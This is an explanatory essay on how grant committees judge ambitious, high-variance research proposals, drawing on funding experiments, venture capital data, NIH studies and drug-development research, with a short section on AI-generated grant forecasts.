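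Of the 45 projects that had either delivered or failed, two-thirds had delivered. That is a much higher rate than one would expect from hits-based giving, but producing a hit takes much more than delivering a project. One grant paid for a survey of public attitudes to human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. The survey led to a published paper, as planned. Alexander assumed that it would make such trials more likely but found the effect hard to measure. The science grants in general were just as hard to judge, although many had led to papers.

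A few grants supplied most of the value that Alexander could identify. Startups from the program were together worth roughly $50 million, and Alexander knew of only three that had passed $1 million. As a rough check, Alexander supposed that an early investor would have owned 5% of them, or $2.5 million. About a fifth of the grants had gone to startups, so if the others did equally well, they would add another $10 million, for a total of about four times what the program cost. But this assumes that the charities and researchers did as well as the startups, which is what a funder would want to find out, and Alexander did not put much weight on the result.

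Alexander also found that when a proposal had seemed like a cool idea with no clear way to pay off, that doubt was almost always correct. Applicants with strong credentials usually did better than small, unproven groups, and people who wrote clear applications tended to be good bets. These are one person's impressions in hindsight, but they suggest that some failures could have been predicted. Alexander thought this was true of a group developing open-source vaccines, whose work mostly fizzled out once COVID became less urgent.

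The LTFF's managers also looked back at some of their grants, including one to Manifold, a prediction market site. Manifold had also received $20,000 from ACX Grants, and Alexander considers it a standout success. Linchuan Zhang, who recommended the LTFF's $200,000 grant in early 2022, was unsure about it at first and later felt very good about it. By June 2023, as Bergal and colleagues record, Zhang was less sure what the grant had been worth. Manifold had done at least as well as expected, but startup valuations had fallen and the fund had much less money, so $200,000 now meant giving up more. If both funders counted Manifold as a full success, they would be counting the same success twice.

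Peter Hurford's *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* offered $1,500, later $2,000, for a study of whether hits-based funders beat cautious ones, using large foundations and government agencies from 1975 to 2000. The plan was to pick the five that took the most risks and the five that relied most on evidence, then rank a sample of their grants without knowing who had made them. Hurford gave up in August 2017. Most of the big foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and the records that did exist usually started after 2000.

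### Forecasts made by AI

Forecasts written before a grant avoid some of these problems, and AI systems can now produce them cheaply. In July 2026 FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, updated its estimates of what more than a dozen AI safety projects would achieve at different levels of funding, including none. The difference between the funded and unfunded estimates is an estimate of what the grant adds, which can't be worked out from hit rates alone. For Forethought, a research group, success means that two official documents from governments or leading AI companies cite its new work as a basis for action by December 2028.

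Some of the most useful findings came from checking the facts behind a proposal. Apart Research said in a mid-2025 proposal that its funding was about to run out, but a year later it was still operating with about four full-time staff. Timaeus, another AI safety group, had merged into a much larger nonprofit since asking for money, so a small grant would now add little. A committee with three hours per application could easily miss either fact.

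The forecasts depend heavily on how FutureSearch defined success. To make the outcomes checkable, it mostly required formal, public signs of influence, which are rare even for useful work. Many potential users already rely on tools from Transluce, which helps people study the behavior of AI systems, but they seldom name such tools in official documents. A low probability for Transluce may therefore mean only that its users will not credit it publicly. After comparing its forecasts with one another, FutureSearch lowered many of them for this reason. If it has misjudged how often institutions credit outside groups, many of its estimates will be wrong at once, and nobody will know how accurate they were until the deadlines pass.

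The same problem would limit a committee that used an AI model as an extra reviewer. The model could score a proposal a hundred times, but the scores would share whatever mistakes the model tends to make. The formula for averaging assumes independent reviewers, so it would greatly overstate how reliable the average of those scores was.

### How many grants it takes to learn a hit rate

A committee could in principle use past results to learn whether its ambitious grants succeed 5% of the time or only 2.7%, the break-even rate in the running example. But the chance that ten such grants all fail is 60% at the higher rate and 76% at the lower one, so a committee would learn little from ten failures about whether the grants were worth funding.

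A standard formula gives the number of grants needed to tell two success rates, *p₀* and *p₁*, apart:

**grants needed = [1.64 × √(p₀ × (1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²**

The figures 1.64 and 0.84 allow a 5% chance of concluding that the rate is 5% when it is really 2.7%, and a 20% chance of missing a true rate of 5%. The formula gives about 370 grants, and an exact calculation gives about 400. At ten ambitious grants a year, reaching 400 would take four decades. So many grants are needed because hits are rare. With the same error rates, about ten grants would show whether safe projects succeed 80% of the time or only 40%.

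A program the size of ACX Grants falls far short of the 400 grants needed. Suppose all 73 of its grants had been equally ambitious and three had become hits. That result would be only about 1.2 times as likely at a 5% hit rate as at 2.7%. A single hit among the 11 grants with unknown or private outcomes would also raise the count by a third. The LTFF made about 250 grants a year at its busiest, enough to reach 400 in under two years, but many of those grants were not long shots, and somebody would have had to follow every one to the end.

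Slow results make the problem worse. In the table above, a third of second-round projects were still under way after one year, compared with 15% of first-round projects after three years. Some first-round projects will need much longer, including a deworming drug that has reached the second of the usual three phases of human trials. A committee may have replaced most of its members before such results arrive.

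Even with a correct hit rate, a committee also needs to know what a hit is worth. When there are only a handful of hits, one unusually large success can change the average payoff several times over. The NIH data have a milder skew of the same kind, with a median of 116 citations per grant and an average of 291. The hit rate also leaves out rejected proposals. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the program funded 42 of 654 applications in its third round and turned away some good ideas because it could not evaluate them in enough depth. If one of those ideas succeeds with someone else's money, the program's hit rate will not reflect the mistake of rejecting it.

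Committees can learn faster from a project's intermediate steps. If a step succeeds about half the time, a little over twenty grants are enough to distinguish that rate from 25%, and members may see the results within a year. They could record a probability of success for each step before voting and check it afterward, for both funded and rejected proposals. Success at the last step, from a result that works to one that changes a field, would still be too rare for a small committee to learn from its own grants.

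## Why ambitious proposals lose in direct comparison

Because hits are so rare, a committee could turn down every ambitious proposal for years and never learn from its results whether it was making a mistake. Researchers can study how evaluators choose much sooner, by checking whether they treat ambitious and safe proposals of similar overall quality alike. The drug company's contest gave Krieger and Nanda a good opportunity to do this, because the company let them survey employees watching the twelve finalists present.

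### Scoring and then choosing at the drug company

The company's managers had started the contest because they thought their scientists rejected risky ideas too quickly. Most of these scientists came from academic labs, where they had learned to look for flaws in every proposal.

The company held the event online because of the pandemic, so the audience saw exactly what the official panel saw and could not overhear each other's opinions. The finalists presented in three sessions of four. After each pitch, audience members scored the project from 1 to 5 on the five attributes that the contest's reviewers had used. This produced 503 evaluations from 141 participants, counting people once for each session they attended. More than two-thirds held an MD or a PhD, and they had worked at the company for 11 years on average. At the end of each session, Krieger and Nanda asked them to divide 100 hypothetical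 dollars among the four projects. Only 61 participants did so.

The average scores were close, from 3.3 for the lowest finalist to 4.0 for the highest. Krieger and Nanda used each person's scores to predict how that person would divide the money:

**predicted allocation = 100 × the project's weighted score ÷ the sum of the four weighted scores**

The weighted score uses the contest's own weights. The paper illustrates the formula with four projects that score 4.5, 3.5, 3 and 2, and gives predicted allocations of $33.33, $25.93, $22.22 and $18.52. The scores add up to 13, so the correct amounts are $34.62, $26.92, $23.08 and $15.38. The printed amounts would be right if the last score were 2.5, so the example probably contains a misprint.

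Participants' allocations varied much more than the formula predicted. It would have given most projects between $20 and $30, but the middle half of the allocations ran from $4.50 to $43.50. Polite scoring may explain some of this, since a person who scores four colleagues' projects 4.0, 3.9, 3.8 and 3.7 may want to fund only the first two. But that would stretch the differences between projects without changing their order, and in about 45% of cases a project moved at least one place between a person's scores and allocations. Participants probably hadn't forgotten their scores, because the survey displayed each person's weighted scores above the sliders.

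Projects with high potential but little chance of quick execution did worst. Participants gave a project about $2.37 less than predicted for each point by which its score for transformational potential exceeded its score for timescale. The table shows this effect for two invented projects in a session where all four projects have the same weighted score.

| Attribute (weight) | Ambitious project | Balanced project |
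|---|---|---|
| Transformational potential (3) | 5 | 3 |
| Breadth of application (1) | 4 | 3 |
| Time to first prototype (1) | 1 | 4 |
| Feasibility (2) | 2 | 4 |
| Team (2) | 4 | 4 |
| Weighted score | 32 ÷ 9 = 3.6 | 32 ÷ 9 = 3.6 |
| Predicted allocation | $25.00 | $25.00 |
| Allocation after the penalty or bonus | $15.50 | $27.37 |

The ambitious project loses $9.50, or 38% of an average allocation. This estimate is uncertain. Its 95% range runs from about $2 to $17, and it extrapolates to the largest possible gap from evaluations in which the gap was usually much smaller. Even so, the penalty is large compared with the differences in quality. In the same analysis, each extra dollar of predicted allocation was associated with about $3.17 of actual allocation. To make up $9.50, a project would need about $3 more in predicted allocation, or a weighted score about 0.6 points higher, ignoring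 any bonus for moving up the ranking. The best and worst finalists were only 0.7 points apart.

Krieger and Nanda first described this as a penalty for uneven scores, meaning evaluators preferred a project that was decent at everything to one with great strengths and obvious weaknesses. Krieger (2022) still described it that way in an August summary. In *Scoring and Funding Breakthrough Ideas*, revised in November 2023, Krieger, Nanda and colleagues (2022) instead conclude that evaluators gave execution more weight than the company had asked them to.

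These descriptions imply different results for a project that is very feasible but not very transformational. A dislike of uneven scores would hurt it, whereas extra weight on execution would help it. The 2021 figures fit extra weight on execution better. Projects that scored higher on feasibility than on breadth tended to receive more than predicted. The penalty for unevenness also shrank by about a third and lost statistical significance once Krieger and Nanda accounted for a project's individual scores.

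The money was hypothetical, and Krieger and Nanda had no data on the projects' outcomes, so they could not tell whether the audience chose badly. More than half of the participants left before the allocation step. Participants also scored each project before the panel questioned the team, but they divided the money afterward, so weaknesses revealed by the questioning could explain part of the shift.

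The official panel, which had money to spend, seemed less wary of risk than the audience. It funded three of the four projects with the highest audience averages. The other project it funded ranked ninth with the audience overall, with a below-average score, but third on transformational potential. Krieger and Nanda expect the penalty to be larger in ordinary funding committees, since this contest openly celebrated risky ideas. That is plausible, but nobody has repeated the exercise with such a committee.

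### Novelty and closeness to the topic

Ambitious proposals are often novel, and novelty is easier to measure than ambition. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, describe a grant competition they helped to run at an American medical school for research on hormone-related disease. Each of 142 researchers from the school scored 15 proposals, drawn at random from a pool of 150, for likely impact on a scale of 1 to 10. Reviewers and applicants did not know each other's identities. The team measured novelty by having a librarian label each proposal with the standard keywords that index medical papers, then counting how many pairs of those keywords had never appeared together in an earlier paper.

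The most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel, after adjusting for topic, length and the applicant's record. That figure comes from fitting a straight line, but the actual pattern was curved. Scores rose with novelty among the more conventional proposals and fell sharply only in the most novel fifth.

This part of the study is weaker than the rest because nobody can assign novelty at random. It also covers only 689 of the 2,130 evaluations, those of applicants from the school itself. Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that the most novel proposals may have been worse. They note, however, that riskier ideas should also have divided the reviewers more, and that reviewers disagreed no more about novel proposals than about others. One possible reason is that reviewers could not tell which novel ideas might have a very large payoff.

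The experiment did assign reviewers at random, so it gives firmer evidence about how a reviewer's closeness to the topic affects scores. Reviewers whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it roughly one point lower than those whose work was furthest away. Ranking the 150 proposals by their closest experts' scores, instead of by all reviewers' mean scores, moved a proposal by 32 places on average. Boudreau and colleagues think any reader can see a proposal's merits, but experts notice more of its technical problems.

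At the drug company, by contrast, people who called themselves experts on a project scored it about 0.3 points higher than others did and gave it roughly $5 to $8 more. One likely reason is that they could see who was presenting and often knew the presenter. Employees also scored projects from their own division slightly higher. Experts on a small committee in a close-knit field, where members know many applicants, could therefore score proposals too generously.

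An expert's range of knowledge may also matter. *When Does Project Feasibility Drive Technological Innovation* (2023) describes an experiment with NASA in which 374 evaluators rated 101 designs for robotics problems. Evaluators with expertise in only one of the relevant fields preferred feasible designs to novel ones, but this preference was weaker among those who knew several. That is mildly encouraging for small committees, whose members often cover many subjects, although generalists also tend to make rougher estimates.

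Novel research is not always risky, and the difference between novelty and risk affects who gets funded. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) studied 103,164 cycles of funding that the NIH awarded to individual scientists from 1980 to 2015. They looked at whether the agency renewed each grant, and used the papers from the grant to measure how much risk the scientist had taken. The table compares the riskiest tenth of grants with the least risky tenth.

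| Measure of risk | Fall in renewal rate | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the grant's most and least cited papers | 9.5 percentage points | 20.5% |
| Papers that displaced earlier work, so that later scientists cited them without their sources | 11.1 percentage points | 24.4% |
| Distance from the scientist's own earlier research | 6.9 percentage points | 15.2% |
| Distance from what other funded scientists in the area studied | 4.0 percentage points | 9.5% |

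Grants for more novel research were renewed more often, and Azoulay and Greenblatt suggest this may be because funders favor safe forms of novelty, such as applying a proven method to a fashionable new topic. Reviewers in Boudreau's study also rewarded small amounts of novelty.

This evidence comes from real decisions about large sums of money, but it is less direct than an experiment. Reviewers may have been reacting to poor results in the first round rather than to a risky plan. The study also leaves out every proposal that the NIH rejected at the start. Still, any committee that decides on renewals faces a similar problem, because an ambitious project with a 5% chance of success will usually have little to show when its first grant ends, even if funding it was the right decision.

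### How criticism and disagreement affect scores

Committee members also influence one another. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021) tested whether criticism moves reviewers further than praise does. In two medical research competitions that awarded more than $250,000, 369 reviewers completed 761 evaluations of 97 proposals. After submitting a score, most reviewers saw a range of invented scores, supposedly from other reviewers, that could be lower than, higher than or about the same as their own. They could then revise their scores, on a scale that ran to 8 in the first competition and 9 in the second.

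Reviewers who saw lower scores cut their own by about 0.73 points on average, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.46. In the second competition, reviewers also explained their decisions. Those who had seen lower scores were more likely to write about the proposal itself, and many reported flaws they had not mentioned before. One reviewer lowered their score from 5 to 3 after seeing scores of 1 to 3, and complained that the applicants had not dealt with a factor that could distort their results, although no real colleague had criticized the proposal.

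The size of the difference is less certain than these averages suggest. Reviewers with very low first scores could see only higher ones, and those with very high first scores could see only lower ones. Reviewers with middling scores could see either. In the simplest comparison, this group dropped their scores by 0.63 points after seeing lower ones and raised them by 0.56 after seeing higher ones. When Lane and colleagues compared the same reviewer's responses to different proposals, the drop was 0.91 and the rise 0.51. Lower scores moved reviewers further in every version of the analysis, but the gap ranged from 0.06 to 0.40 points.

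This could hurt ambitious proposals, which are more likely to divide a committee. Suppose four members all give a safe proposal a 5 and give an ambitious one 8, 8, 2 and 2. Both average 5. If members then see the opposing scores and respond as Lane's reviewers did, each 8 falls to 7.27 and each 2 rises to 2.46. The ambitious proposal's average drops to about 4.87, while the safe proposal's stays at 5. The drop is small but would break the tie. Discussion could have a larger effect, since members would also hear arguments, or a smaller one if a supporter argued well.

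Scientists do not seem to dislike disagreement among reviewers in itself. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, asked 313 biomedical researchers with NIH grants to act as funders. The researchers ranked real projects four at a time, using titles, optional abstracts and 30 made-up reviewer scores per project. The average score mattered most, but when averages were equal, the researchers preferred the project on which reviewers disagreed more. They would accept an average about 0.1 points lower on a nine-point scale if the variance of the scores rose by 1.

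Unlike the reviewers in Lane's experiments, these researchers gave low and high scores about equal weight. They valued disagreement among reviewers most on projects close to their own field, and almost not at all on projects far from it. They did not give extra credit to projects whose reviewers split into two opposed camps. Applying their preferences to scores from several studies changed about 5% of funding decisions, and applying those of the closest experts changed about 10%.

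In a separate experiment, Carson and colleagues asked 250 researchers to pick four of ten projects, then told them they could afford only three. The researchers tended to drop a project on which reviewers disagreed. When the budget instead grew to cover five, they showed no particular preference for adding such a project. If committees behave the same way, a temporary budget cut would eliminate divisive proposals, and the next increase would not restore them.

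Only about 9% of the scientists whom Carson and colleagues contacted completed either experiment, and those who did were not allocating real money. Reviewers can also disagree about a proposal for reasons that have nothing to do with its ambition, such as a badly written methods section, so a preference for proposals that divide reviewers is only loosely related to a preference for ambitious research.

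### Testing the explanations

Fear of blame can explain at most part of why ambitious proposals lose. A failed grant is usually easier to see than a missed breakthrough, and Azoulay and Greenblatt point out that officials at public agencies answer to politicians, who may prefer steady success to many failures and an occasional triumph. But the drug company's audience penalized ambitious projects even when dividing imaginary money in a survey that did not ask for their names. Lane's reviewers were also anonymous to each other. The drug company's official panel, whose members others could have blamed, backed the low-scoring but transformational project.

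Habitual skepticism fits more of the evidence. Scientists learn to look for weaknesses in every claim, which is useful when they review finished work, whose strengths are already visible. A proposal's strengths mostly lie in the future, so a skeptical reviewer can end up with a long list of problems and little to weigh against them. The harsher scores from close experts fit this account, as do the extra flaws that Lane's reviewers found. At the drug company, each additional decade of service was associated with scores about 0.09 points lower, a small effect.

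Carson's researchers had the same kind of training, though, and were drawn to controversial projects. The difference may be that they were weighing other people's scores and had no reason to hunt for flaws, while the reviewers in the other experiments judged the proposals directly. If so, scientific training does not make people averse to risk in general, but reviewing a proposal line by line can make them more cautious.

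A proposal's weaknesses may also be easier to point out than its strengths. A member can cite a missing control group, but a colleague who thinks the project could open a new field has nothing so definite to cite. This could matter a great deal in a meeting, but it cannot fully explain the drug company's results, because the audience divided its money without discussion. People may still find weaknesses more convincing when they are thinking alone.

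Part of the penalty on risky projects may be sound judgment. Krieger and Nanda measured the penalty against the company's weighted total, but an evaluator weighing expected value should give a project that is very unlikely to work less than that total implies. Evaluators can also probably judge whether a prototype will be ready in 18 months more reliably than whether an idea will transform a field, and it makes sense to discount less reliable estimates more heavily.

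Multiplying marks out of five can also mislead. In the running example, a committee might give the safe proposal 2 for potential and 5 for feasibility, and the ambitious one 5 and 1. The safe proposal then scores 10 and the ambitious one 5, even though the ambitious one has nearly twice the expected value. Its payoff is thirty times as large, which a five-point scale cannot show. The audience's caution could therefore have been too strong or too weak, and it is impossible to tell which from its scores alone.

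Azoulay and Greenblatt propose a way to tell when funders are too cautious. They accept that funders should sometimes discourage risk, because scientists can be too optimistic about their own projects. But they argue that a funder should tolerate risk most where it knows least, as with new investigators and new fields, because it could learn the most from funding them. Instead, they found that the penalty for risk was sharper for new investigators and tended to be sharper for more novel research. Later patents also cited the riskier renewed grants more often than the safer ones.

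Neither finding is decisive. When a committee knows little about a proposal, its estimate can also be noisier, which is a reason to discount that estimate more. Whether a sharper penalty is a mistake depends on whether the true value of new fields varies more than the chance error in reviewers' estimates. The patent result has another weakness. If reviewers hold risky proposals to a higher standard, the ones they fund will look better on average even if that standard is right. A better test would compare the risky and safe grants that only just passed.

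### Evidence that would tell the explanations apart

Funders could change one condition of review at a time and see whether the penalty for ambitious projects changes. Each of the following experiments would test a different explanation of the penalty.

| Experiment | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|
| Tell half of the members that the fund will publish their names beside the grants they back | Fear of blame: the penalty grows for those members |
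| Give the same proposals to people with and without research training | Habits of skepticism: the trained group penalizes ambitious projects more |
| Ask half of the members to write out the best case for a project before they list its weaknesses | Weaknesses are easier to argue: the penalty shrinks for those members |
| Give half of the members reliable new evidence about a project's payoff | Sensible discounting: their allocations follow their scores for potential more closely |

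A small fund could run the exercise of writing out the best case without spending extra money, but it would need to combine results from many rounds to detect a modest effect. Large agencies are better placed to detect one. Azoulay (2023) proposed four randomized trials within the NIH's review process, and suggested using its records of rejected applications to check whether the penalty already exists when scientists first apply.

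These experiments could show why evaluators mark ambitious projects down, but not whether they are right to. To test that, a funder would have to support some ambitious proposals that just missed the funding cutoff and compare their results with those of safe proposals that just made it. The two groups should produce about the same value per dollar if the committee's discount is right, and the ambitious group should produce more if the discount is too large. At success rates of a few percent, such a trial would need hundreds of grants.

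Research that takes months instead of decades offers a faster test. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) follows up on a blinded comparison in which experts rated AI-generated research ideas as more novel than human ones and scored them higher on average. It tests whether those ratings hold up when researchers carry out the ideas. The same design would suit a grant committee. Evaluators would score a mix of ambitious and safe ideas, researchers would carry out all of them, and a second group would judge the results without knowing the first scores. If the scores of the ambitious ideas fell more than those of the safe ideas, some discount would be justified, and the size of the drop would suggest how much.

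## The portfolio argument for high-variance projects

An evaluator who judges proposals one at a time sees that each ambitious one will probably fail. Supporters of hits-based giving reply that a committee should judge its grants as a set. Their argument has four steps:

1. A committee should care about the total good its grants do, not about how many of them succeed.
2. A few projects produce most of that good.
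3. Nobody can reliably tell beforehand which projects those will be.
4. The committee should therefore choose the set of grants with the highest expected total, even if most of them will fail.

The portfolio argument assumes that only the total good matters, which is a value judgment. It also assumes that a few projects produce most of that good and that nobody can pick them out in advance. Those are factual claims that need evidence.

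### Historical hits and complete portfolios

In a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky drew on past philanthropic successes. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research on crop yields in poor countries that led to the Green Revolution, which by some accounts saved more than a billion people from starvation. The philanthropist Katharine McCormick paid for crucial early research on the contraceptive pill when nobody else would. Karnofsky argued that a portfolio with one such success and many failures would still have done very well per dollar.

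Karnofsky chose these cases because they succeeded, so they can't show how many failures to expect for each success. He acknowledges this but considers the problem limited, because the donors were prominent and a list of the leading philanthropists of their day would have been short. But one donor can make hundreds of grants, so a short list of donors doesn't show how many grants failed. Coefficient Giving lists both hits and disappointments among its own grants, but does not say how many fall into each group. It began funding David Baker's work on protein design in 2017, and Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Its grants for gene drives, a genetic technology meant to combat malaria, have advanced the science but not yet saved lives.

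Venture capital has better records, because researchers can trace what happened to all the young companies that venture capitalists bought shares in. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, found that about 55% of American startups that received their first early-stage venture funding between 1985 and 2009 ended at a loss. The 6% that returned more than five times the money invested produced about half of all gross returns. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, found that the top 10% of innovations captured between 48% and 93% of the returns, depending on the sample.

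Kerr and colleagues also obtained the scores that partners at one very successful venture firm gave each company when they first invested. The correlation between those scores and the eventual returns was 0.1, so the scores explained about 1% of the variation in returns. Fang and colleagues found that NIH scores explained about the same share of the variation in citations. The partners had already turned down the companies they liked least, so they may still have been good at spotting weak ones.

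The closest example from charity is Development Innovation Ventures (DIV), a fund the US Agency for International Development (USAID) ran to test new ways of helping poor people. The economists Duflo and Kremer (2023), who helped set it up, analyzed the 41 innovations it funded in its first two years. Nine reached more than a million people. Five of those nine, the only ones whose benefits they could express in dollars, had produced $281 million in social benefits by 2019, about 17 times the cost of the whole portfolio. NYU Abu Dhabi Institute's *Is Development Economics a Good Investment?* (2021) says this method gives a lower bound, because it compares the benefits of a few successes with the cost of all the projects. However, governments and other donors helped spread some of the innovations, so DIV may not deserve all the credit.

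High-risk projects can be less cost-effective than proven ones. *High-risk high-reward philanthropy* cites a 2018 comparison by the research group Rethink Priorities between developing seven vaccines and donating to the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets. Three of the vaccines came out ahead, but only by a factor of about two if 60% of people received them. The other four looked considerably worse, and the worst was 40 times less cost-effective than the bed nets.

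The most radical ideas are not necessarily the most valuable. The business school IESE (2026) reports that a small minority of patents produces most of the economic gains, but that these are not the most technologically extreme ones. A committee seeking large payoffs should treat novelty as at most a rough sign of them.

### What ten long shots look like

In the running example, ten ambitious grants have an expected value of 30 units, against 16 for ten safe ones. A single hit is worth 60 units, and ten safe grants can never produce more than 20, so one hit is enough to win the comparison. The chance of getting none is:

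**chance of no hits = (1 − p)ⁿ**

If a committee funds ten ambitious projects, each with an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The ambitious portfolio therefore does worse than the safe one more often than not, despite its higher expected value.

| Number of grants | Chance of no hits at 5% each | Chance of no hits at 2.7% each | Chance of beating the same number of safe grants, at 5% each |
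|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 87% | 23% |
| 10 | 60% | 76% | 40% |
| 20 | 36% | 58% | 64% |
| 45 | 10% | 29% | 67% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 6% | 88% |

A fund needs 45 grants, costing $4.5 million, for a 90% chance of at least one hit. A single hit would not justify the strategy in hindsight, because 45 safe grants would produce about 72 units. If the true chance of success is 2.7%, the break-even rate, the fund needs about 85 grants for the same 90% chance.

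Large portfolios remain volatile too. A hundred ambitious grants have an expected value of 300 units and a standard deviation of about 131. The example gives every hit the same value, while real hits vary enormously. Scherer and Harhoff conclude that returns are so skewed that substantial variation remains even with a large number of projects. They also argue against judging a technology program badly for many failures, since the few big successes matter most.

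A fund that makes ten grants a year and cares only about the total good should still choose the ambitious projects. It would have a 60% chance of achieving nothing, but other funders are making bets at the same time. Five such funds backing 50 different projects would have a 92% chance of at least one success between them. If they all switched to safe projects to protect their own records, together they would give up 70 units of expected value.

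The fund should, however, tell its members and donors beforehand that the likeliest result of a year's grants is nothing at all.

### When variance itself is useful

The ambitious grants are the better choice in this comparison only because their expected value is higher. At the break-even rate of 2.7%, their much wider spread of outcomes would be no reason to prefer them. People who defend high-risk funding often confuse high variance with high expected value.

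Variance becomes valuable when a funder can pay in stages, stop the projects that are failing and put more money into those that are working. Suppose a $100,000 project has a 10% chance of being worth $1 million and is otherwise worth nothing. Its expected value equals its cost, so a funder that pays for all of it breaks even on average. Now suppose that the first $20,000 pays for a pilot that reveals whether the project can work, and the funder spends the other $80,000 only if it can:

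**expected gain = 10% × ($1,000,000 − $80,000) − $20,000 = $72,000**

The whole gain comes from not spending another $80,000 on the nine in ten projects whose pilots fail. The average cost per project falls from $100,000 to $28,000, so a small fund can try many more ideas. With $1 million, it could run 30 pilots for $600,000 and keep $400,000 to continue up to five of them. It would have a 96% chance of at least one success, compared with 65% if it paid for ten projects in full, and would average 2.9 successes instead of one. There is about a 7% chance that more than five pilots would succeed and the fund couldn't continue them all.

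A pilot can be worth running even if it does not settle the question. Kerr and colleagues describe a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000, so it loses $10 on average. A pilot has a 10% chance of a good result, which would raise the project's chance of success to 10%. The project would then be worth $890 on average after its costs. Since a good result happens one time in ten, the pilot is worth running if it costs less than $89.

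Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, worked out a general rule for when to continue. In their model, a funder pays as the project goes along, collects the benefit only at the end and can stop at any time. The funder should continue as long as:

**C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ]**

*C* is the expected cost of finishing the project, and *μ* is the current estimate of the final benefit. *Y* is a random number from a bell curve with a mean of zero and the same standard deviation as that estimate. The right-hand side is the average value of *Y* when it is at least *μ*. The rule gives the lowest expected benefit at which a project with $100,000 still to spend is worth continuing:

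| Standard deviation of the final benefit | Lowest expected benefit at which to continue |
|---|---|
| $0 | $100,000 |
| $50,000 | about $79,000 |
| $100,000 | about $30,000 |
| $200,000 | about −$104,000 |

The more uncertain the benefit, the lower the estimated benefit a funder should accept, because the funder can learn more from the next stage. With enough uncertainty, continuing can be right even when the expected benefit is negative, since the funder would stop before a bad result occurred. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, including that uncertainty shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost.

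Venture capitalists pay startups in rounds tied to milestones, such as showing that a technology works or that customers will buy it, and many of their companies never get another round. According to Kerr and colleagues, some of the best venture firms are among those that abandon the most projects. *High-risk high-reward philanthropy* reports that funds that returned more than five times their investors' money had a higher share of losing deals than funds that returned two to five times. They did better because their biggest successes returned about 70 times the investment, compared with about 20 times at average funds.

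Kerr and colleagues also compared venture-backed companies that started between 1986 and 1997 with similar companies that had no venture funding. By 2007, 75% of the venture-backed companies had closed, compared with 66% of the others. But the venture-backed survivors employed 3.6 times as many people as their whole group had at the start, while the other survivors employed two-thirds as many as their group had. Venture capitalists may have picked better companies, so staged funding may not explain the difference.

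### The difficulties of paying in stages

Kerr and colleagues argue that large companies are bad at stopping projects because managers worry about their careers, there is usually some money left to keep going, and early results are often ambiguous enough for supporters to read them favorably. Organizations that cannot stop projects tend to start less experimental ones. Stopping a project may be even harder for a committee whose members know the grantees personally. Venture firms often bring in a new investor at each round so that an outsider judges the company. A small committee could similarly ask a member who had no part in the original grant to decide whether to continue it.

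A pilot can also end a project that would have succeeded. Suppose the ambitious proposal in the running example begins with a $20,000 pilot that always exposes a project that cannot work, and the committee spends any savings on safe proposals. If the pilot never ends a project that would have become a hit, the expected value of the $100,000 rises from 3.0 units to about 4.2. But if it ends more than about 40% of such projects, the committee would do better to pay the whole grant at once. Ending good projects is a real danger because unconvincing first results are common in new research. Azoulay and Greenblatt's finding that the NIH renews risky grants less often suggests that reviewers may stop too many of them.

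Some fields also have no cheap early test. Venture capitalists briefly invested heavily in biofuel and solar power, but mostly withdrew when they learned that such companies had to build large plants to find out whether the technology would be profitable. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, found that investors who give small sums to many startups have favored ideas whose prospects can be tested quickly and cheaply. As a result, the share of innovation in complex technologies has fallen. A research committee that required pilots would probably also come to favor projects with results in six months over theory that takes five years.

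### What failed projects are worth

A failed project can save other researchers from the same mistake or show them a better route, but the running example gives it no value, and neither do the standard calculations that drug companies use. Drug development is a good place to measure this benefit because companies have to disclose their clinical trials and chemists can compare the structures of molecules.

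Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou (2021), in *Missing Novelty in Drug Development*, measured a drug's novelty by how little its structure overlapped with that of earlier drugs. Drugs one standard deviation more novel were 24% less likely to be approved by US regulators. Patents on the more novel drugs were worth about 10% more, judging by how the companies' share prices responded, even though those patents usually date from before anyone knew whether the drug would work.

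The follow-up study *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment* (Frankel, Krieger and colleagues, 2025) linked each drug to its "successors", later drugs with a very similar structure. Successors of drugs that never won approval earned more than $16 billion a year in total, compared with about $10 billion for successors of approved drugs. Approved drugs led to more successor revenue on average, but far more drugs were never approved. A one-standard-deviation increase in novelty was associated with about $2.2 million (32%) more successor revenue a year.

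The unapproved drug telapristone ran into safety problems during a trial for uterine fibroids, but one of its five successors, the emergency contraceptive ulipristal, is now on the World Health Organization's list of essential medicines. The Japanese company Sankyo abandoned the first statin because of side effects in animals, but the drug inspired other statins, including the atorvastatin in Coefficient Giving's tuberculosis trial. Chicago Booth's *Why New Drugs Are Worth Pursuing* traces part of the speed of the COVID vaccines to an HIV vaccine that failed seven years earlier. According to a 2023 draft by Frankel and colleagues, scientists suspected that the HIV vaccine's DNA broke down before it reached the cell nucleus. This led them toward mRNA, which does not have to reach the nucleus, and toward better ways to protect genetic material.

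These figures probably overstate what the failures caused. Somebody might have developed the successors without the failures, and revenue doesn't measure profit or health. Some of the drugs that Frankel and colleagues count as unapproved were still in development, but excluding them might not reduce the total much, because recent drugs have had little time to lead to successors.

Counting even a small benefit from failed projects favors ambitious ones, because they fail so often. Suppose each failure in the running example is worth half a unit to other researchers. The expected value of the ambitious proposal rises by 0.475 units and that of the safe one by 0.1. The success rate the ambitious proposal needs to match the safe one then falls from about 2.7% to 2.0%.

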